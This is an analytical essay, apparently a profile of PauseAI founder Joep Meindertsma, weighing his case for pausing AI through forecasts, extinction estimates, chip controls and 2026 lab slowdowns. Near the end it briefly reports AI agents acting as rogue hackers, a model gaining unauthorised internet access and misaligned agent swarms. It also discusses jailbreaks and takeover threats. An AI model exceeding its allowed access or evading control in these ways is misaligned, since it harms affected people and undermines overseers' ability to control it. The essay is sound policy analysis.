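Halving a key reduces the attacker's work by far more than half. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack. In *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, reports the weakness without disputing it. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the result "very meaningful" but points out that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics.

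HAWK alone doesn't show that AI hacks better than the best hackers, because finding a flaw in a signature scheme that nobody uses yet is a different skill from breaking into a defended network. Anthropic's statement that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in "almost every piece of software we pointed it at" is more direct evidence. Neither case tested AI against top hackers, but AI has clearly reached expert level in parts of this work, and PauseAI's reassurance that it can't reach that level is out of date.

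Anthropic's account also suggests why self-improvement might not happen in minutes. When a researcher asked Mythos to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, its first answer was that there was nothing to find. After the researcher repeatedly told it to look for something worth publishing, it found an improved attack in about a week. Two people then spent nearly a month checking the method. AI research would face the same delay wherever people insisted on checking the results, though a company in a race might be tempted to let the AI check them.

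### His own predictions

Meindertsma has sometimes estimated how soon dangerous AI could arrive. In June 2023 he saw "a real chance" of superintelligence within a couple of months. That November, *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, an article in the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer (van Heezik, 2023), reported his view that an AI with the potential to end humanity could exist "mogelijk al binnen een jaar" (possibly within a year). The wording is the reporter's, and it does not imply that such an AI would end humanity.

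No such AI is known to have appeared within the year. That is only weak evidence against a claim that it *might* appear, though it would be strong evidence against a claim that it *would*. Someone who trusted two forecasters equally, one who gave the event a 10% chance and one who gave it 1%, should still put about 48% of their trust in the first after a year without it. If the first had said 90%, that share should fall to about 9%.

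However, each year without superintelligence is more evidence against predictions that it could arrive within months. If "a real chance" in a couple of months meant 10%, and Meindertsma had repeated the claim every two months from June 2023 to December 2026, the chance of no superintelligence in that period would be only about 11%. As far as the record shows, he didn't keep repeating it, but his 2023 remarks do look premature. PauseAI's urgency page was more careful, quoting Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2024.

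Meindertsma doesn't need the stronger claim, because he would pause at a probability of about 1%. He made his best prediction in his own words, telling van Heezik that he worried most about malicious people using AI to hack all sorts of systems. He said this could happen fairly soon and would take only an AI better than a good hacker at finding security flaws. Such abilities arrived within about three years, but without the virus he imagined, which would disable or infect most of the world's devices.

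### Why people might underreact

According to PauseAI, one reason most people carry on as usual when the danger is so close is that they keep raising the standard for human-level AI. In the 1990s people saw chess as the great test of AI, then Go, and now that AI passes exams and wins photography contests, they still ask when it will reach human level. PauseAI also thinks that people like to feel special, so they focus on the shrinking list of things they still do better than AI.

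This is partly true, but people can have good reasons to move a goalpost. Chess turned out not to require general intelligence, and nobody could be sure of that until a machine played it well. People also move goalposts closer, as PauseAI did when it counted two out of four tests as enough for weak AGI. The argument continued in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" and the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* faulted both, Huang for never defining AGI and Marcus for asking for something closer to superintelligence.

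PauseAI's next explanation is that people have poor intuition for exponential growth. At the rate Jaffe and Sherburn found, doubling every three months, a model's research efficiency would grow 16-fold in a year, which few people would guess from the doubling time. But even someone with good intuition couldn't be sure of the rate, because the confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months. If the trend lasts, growth in a year could be anything from about 5-fold to more than 130-fold.

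Meindertsma talks more about emotion. He told Greenberg that people can take the risk seriously intellectually without feeling it, and that only the feeling changes what they do. This was true of him during the seven years when he found AI safety merely interesting. He thinks journalists keep a similar "safe distance" from what they report, perhaps because they need to. Greenberg said he felt anxious rather than sad, since people tend to feel sad about what they have accepted as lost and anxious about what they might lose. Meindertsma said he mostly felt sad, which is a stronger reaction than one would expect from his cautious "might".

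All of this explains why people would ignore a real risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is real, because people would also carry on as usual if the alarm were false. Psychology can also bias people the other way, since someone who has grieved over a danger and built a campaign around it may find it hard to conclude that the danger was small.

Meindertsma also thinks people fall into denial because they see nothing they can do, and that they may be more willing to believe bad news if it comes with a way to help. PauseAI tries to offer one through protests and letters to politicians. This approach is sensible for a campaign, but it would presumably also make a false alarm easier to believe.

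## Why he thinks the risk justifies a pause

Even if people underreact to the danger, a pause is justified only if the danger is large enough to outweigh the downsides of pausing. Meindertsma has given a numerical estimate of the danger.

### His estimate

PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* gives Meindertsma's p(doom), his probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparably bad outcome, as 40%. According to a note in the list, the other 60% "consists largely of" futures in which people manage to pause.

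That makes him more pessimistic about a future without a pause than the 40% figure suggests. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, 50 include a pause and go well, 10 go well without one, and 40 end in disaster without one. Then 40 of the 50 futures without a pause end in disaster, or 80%. "Largely" is vague, so the figure could be quite different. If only 35 of the futures included a pause and 40 still ended in disaster, it would be 40 out of 65, or about 62%.

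His 40% estimate therefore depends partly on what he expects governments to do. It would fall if they became more willing to pause, even if nobody learned anything new about AI.

Most other well-known estimates are lower, but they are estimates of different things. The figures below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, except for Meindertsma's own and the one AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave in TIME (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

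| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |
| Joep Meindertsma | 40% | extinction or something comparably bad, allowing for a possible pause |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment team leader at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction within a decade |

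The Corporate Crime Reporter article about Meindertsma cites a survey in which AI researchers estimated, on average, a 14% chance that a superintelligent AI, once built, would lead to very bad outcomes such as extinction. This is close to the mean answer of 14.4% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer, however, was 5%.

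A few very worried people can produce a gap like that. If nine researchers say 5% and a tenth says 95%, their mean is 14%, though none of them believes anything close to that. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The median also depends on how the question is worded, and PauseAI gives a range of 5–10% for different versions.

PauseAI's aeroplane comparison, in which half of the builders see a 10% chance of a crash, matches the top of that range. Few people would board at 5% either, so the comparison still works at the lower figure. A bigger problem is that engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of flights, whereas AI researchers are guessing about something that has never happened. Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But such uncertainty is hardly a reason to proceed. Airline passengers also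 choose to fly, whereas Meindertsma complains that a handful of people are deciding the fate of humanity without asking anyone else.

### When to stop

He would want a pause even if his 40% estimate were far too high. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he asked whether people should wait until the median forecast date for superhuman AI, until the earliest tenth of forecast dates, or only until there is a 1% chance of it. He thought the chance that the next training run would create a dangerous AI was already above 1%, so the time to pause was "right now".

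In their article, Barten and Meindertsma support a threshold of this size by quoting Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Tallinn said he had never met anyone in an AI laboratory who put the risk of the next model "blowing up the planet" below 1%. His claim is more alarming than Meindertsma's, since a dangerous AI might exist without destroying anything, but it is based on his own account of his conversations.

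Meindertsma sets the threshold so low because people could reverse a pause but not the creation of superhuman intelligence. The strength of this argument depends on what people would lose by pausing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the next run creates a dangerous AI, that half of such AIs would kill everyone, and that a one-year pause would prevent 40% of those disasters. The pause would then lower the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 16 million lives on average.

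The pause would also do irreversible harm, because people would die who could have been saved. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that was cured just a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause delayed cures that would have prevented a quarter of those deaths, 15 million more people would die.

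On these invented numbers, the pause's benefits and harms are roughly equal. The case for pausing becomes much stronger if we count the future generations that extinction would prevent, or if we replace 1% with anything like Meindertsma's real estimate. Reversibility is a good reason to accept a lower threshold than usual, but it doesn't show that 1% is the right one.

### What a safe record proves

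Companies have trained many models since 2023 without a catastrophe, but how strongly this counts against his case depends on how much risk is assumed per training run. If each run has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance that 20 runs in a row pass safely is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 10% per run, it is only 12%. Twenty safe runs are therefore strong evidence against an estimate of 10% per run, but very weak evidence against an estimate of 1%. Even at 1% per run, there is an 18% chance of at least one disaster in 20 runs.

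These sums treat every run as equally risky, but the risk presumably grows as models become more capable, so the safety of weak models is little evidence that strong ones are safe. The sums also need a definition of disaster. Meindertsma's phrase "dangerous level AI" could mean an AI that finds serious software flaws cheaply, which companies have already built and the world has survived, or one that could overpower humanity, which nobody is known to have built.

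A record of safe releases can weaken political support for a pause even when it proves little about future risk. The forum post *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that pausing could be right even at a 5% risk. In reply, one commenter imagined a big campaign to stop GPT-5 failing and nothing terrible happening, then the same with GPT-6 and GPT-7. By the time a truly dangerous model arrived, people would ridicule the idea of a pause. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and later models, but slowing down has become a more respectable idea, largely because of the Hugging Face attack.

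### The terms of the pause

In 2023 Barten and Meindertsma wanted governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Regulators would estimate a model's capability from the amount of computation used to train it, and would lower the limit on computation as algorithms improved. If algorithms got 50% more out of the same computation each year, the limit would have to fall to about 13% of its original level within five years.

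Meindertsma prefers a general limit over a list of forbidden skills because nobody can reliably predict which skills a training run will produce. According to the article, the United States and Britain, where the leading companies were based, would act first and at short notice. A treaty including China would follow. In the longer term, manufacturers would make consumer hardware that cannot be used for large-scale training, and authorities would monitor the hardware that can.

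Companies have since built models far more capable than GPT-4, so a pause now would freeze development at a much more dangerous level than Meindertsma wanted.

### Why he rejects milder measures

Meindertsma welcomed the Biden administration's steps toward requiring companies to test models before releasing them, but he favors a pause because he thinks such tests come too late. By the time anyone can test a dangerous model, it already exists. Someone might steal it, or leak it, as happened with Meta's Llama. The tests might also miss something, or users might later give the model tools and a long-term memory that make it more capable than the version the company tested.

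Events in 2026 support both sides. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which is the kind of decision testing is meant to lead to, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

Greenberg suggested that companies might make AI safe by releasing one version, fixing its problems and then building the next. Meindertsma replied that training is so expensive that each new model has to be a big jump. He also doubted that companies set their schedule out of caution, and attributed it to "market pressure and capitalism".

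Competition can push people to keep racing even when they want to slow down. Each company may prefer that everyone go slower, but it does better by racing whether or not its rivals hold back. Meindertsma's example was Elon Musk, who said he would press a button to pause AI if he had one, and then started an AI company because he had no such button. Meindertsma guessed that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were thinking something like "rather me than somebody else", an excuse that a rule binding everyone would remove.

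Meindertsma also supports technical safety research, and says his main reason for a pause is to give the researchers more time. Amodei thinks pausing for this reason made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone much or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

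He has a point, because researchers could not have used GPT-4 to study something like the Hugging Face attack. But waiting until models are dangerous enough to learn from requires knowing when to stop, and Meindertsma's main complaint is that nobody knows that in advance.

### Proof as the condition for resuming

PauseAI's condition for ending the pause is provably safe AI, which may be impossible to build. Greenberg pointed out that an AI able to debug software can also look for flaws to exploit, and can't tell whether the user owns the code. Meindertsma agreed that a provably safe AI might have to be unable to find such flaws, and said he was "not convinced" that anybody could build one.

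Greenberg then pointed out that a flashlight isn't provably safe either, since someone could hit a person over the head with it. Meindertsma didn't know how safe AI should have to be. He thought it might only need to be unable to escape human control, or might need to be much safer than that, and he would leave the standard to mathematicians and safety experts. Setting one would be hard because a proof needs an exact condition, such as that a program never divides by zero, and nobody has an exact description of every way to help someone make a biological weapon.

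Meindertsma conceded all this but maintained that existing systems are "provably not safe". His evidence was jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its makers trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a bomb. Users have jailbroken virtually every large language model that companies have released. One jailbreak disproves the claim that a model always follows its rules, but it doesn't prove that the model could cause a catastrophe, because a model can break its rules and still be too weak to do much harm. Meindertsma can fairly say that nobody has shown these models to be safe, but that is also true of harmless technologies such as the flashlight. Jailbreaks become more serious as models gain dangerous abilities that only their refusals keep from users.

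The TIME article instead requires regulators to be convinced that a model will not risk a takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and researchers to have "decisively solved" the technical alignment problem. This condition is still very demanding, but regulators could accept strong evidence if proof is impossible. PauseAI's condition would in that case turn the pause into a permanent ban.

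### Whether the pause would end

Critics have worried since at least 2023 that a pause could become a permanent ban. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research was short, but the three-month moratorium on nuclear power that Germany announced after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Chips would also keep improving during an AI pause, so the first model trained afterwards might be a huge jump in capability, and governments might be afraid to allow it.

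Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would never restart after a pause. If AI is so valuable, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares critics who fear this to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She admits that the opposite view seems so crazy to her that she may be missing something.

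Meindertsma might be missing the role of money. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI is advancing quickly because of a wave of investment, and that a pause would end this wave and make it hard to restart. Only the gradual improvement of chips would remain. But that improvement would eventually make training cheap, so the argument implies that a pause would cause a long delay rather than a permanent loss. Meindertsma is probably right that people could resume development, but it may take years for anything to happen.

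### Whether everyone would stop

Meindertsma expects reckless companies and countries to carry on if governments handle the pause badly, so he doesn't want to rely on fines. He would make training physically difficult by controlling chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training AI, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC's key machines come from the Dutch company ASML. With so few suppliers, governments could track who buys the hardware.

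This is a sensible answer as long as training a dangerous model takes a huge number of advanced chips. It gets weaker as algorithms improve, because authorities would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. The entrepreneur Max Hodak made a similar complaint in November 2026, on a panel where Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause. Hodak said a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). That seems exaggerated for a pause of a few years, but less so for one lasting decades.

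Chip controls also need governments that want them. In NPO Radio 1's *Techexperts cynisch over AI-pauze Anthropic*, Rob van den Hoven van Genderen, a professor of AI and robot law, predicts that China will never join a pause and that the United States won't pause without China. The philosopher Lode Lauwaert is more hopeful and says the world rejected human cloning before any scandal. But cloning is an easier case because a country that gives it up loses no military or economic advantage.

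### The harm that AI already does

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom has a different complaint. In *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (Bits of Freedom, 2026), its policy adviser Nadia Benaissa writes that people alarmed by the idea of AI killing everybody seem to care mainly about the word "everybody", since AI already helps to kill people in Gaza and Iran. She also objects to data centres' heavy use of energy and drinking water, and to students letting AI do their thinking.

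Meindertsma doesn't deny present harms, and people can care about one danger without ignoring another. Benaissa herself suggests that the companies' warnings might finally make European lawmakers think, though she considers them more likely to ask ChatGPT what to do. Her complaint does show a limit of his proposal, since a pause would leave existing models in use and so do almost nothing about the wars she describes.

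### What the laboratories have done

On the podcast, Meindertsma appealed directly to Altman and Hassabis to support a pause, saying, "I don't think it's too late." In 2026, they and their rivals came somewhat closer to his position.

Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark said he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that, according to Fortune (2026), asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

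Some companies also stopped training for a while. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause, and that "we may have to pace" development, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI gave details of a two-week halt, which Kahn (2026) covers in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. OpenAI says it halted its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after one gained limited internet access. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a partial halt at Anthropic.

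According to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), Amodei published his appeal to slow down on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed the same day that AI needed a slower pace. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

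Barten and Meindertsma predicted in 2023 that measures which looked unrealistic could "rapidly gain support" once people understood the danger. They were partly right, but support grew for a slowdown rather than a pause. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

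The halts so far have shown that a company can survive stopping training for a couple of weeks. They were voluntary, and each company decided when to start again, whereas Meindertsma wants governments to stop every company and decide when any of them may resume. Amodei and Meindertsma come closest to agreeing on self-improving AI. Amodei now wants legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. Barten and Meindertsma want regulators to rule out two dangers before allowing any new frontier model, one of which is an uncontrolled intelligence explosion.
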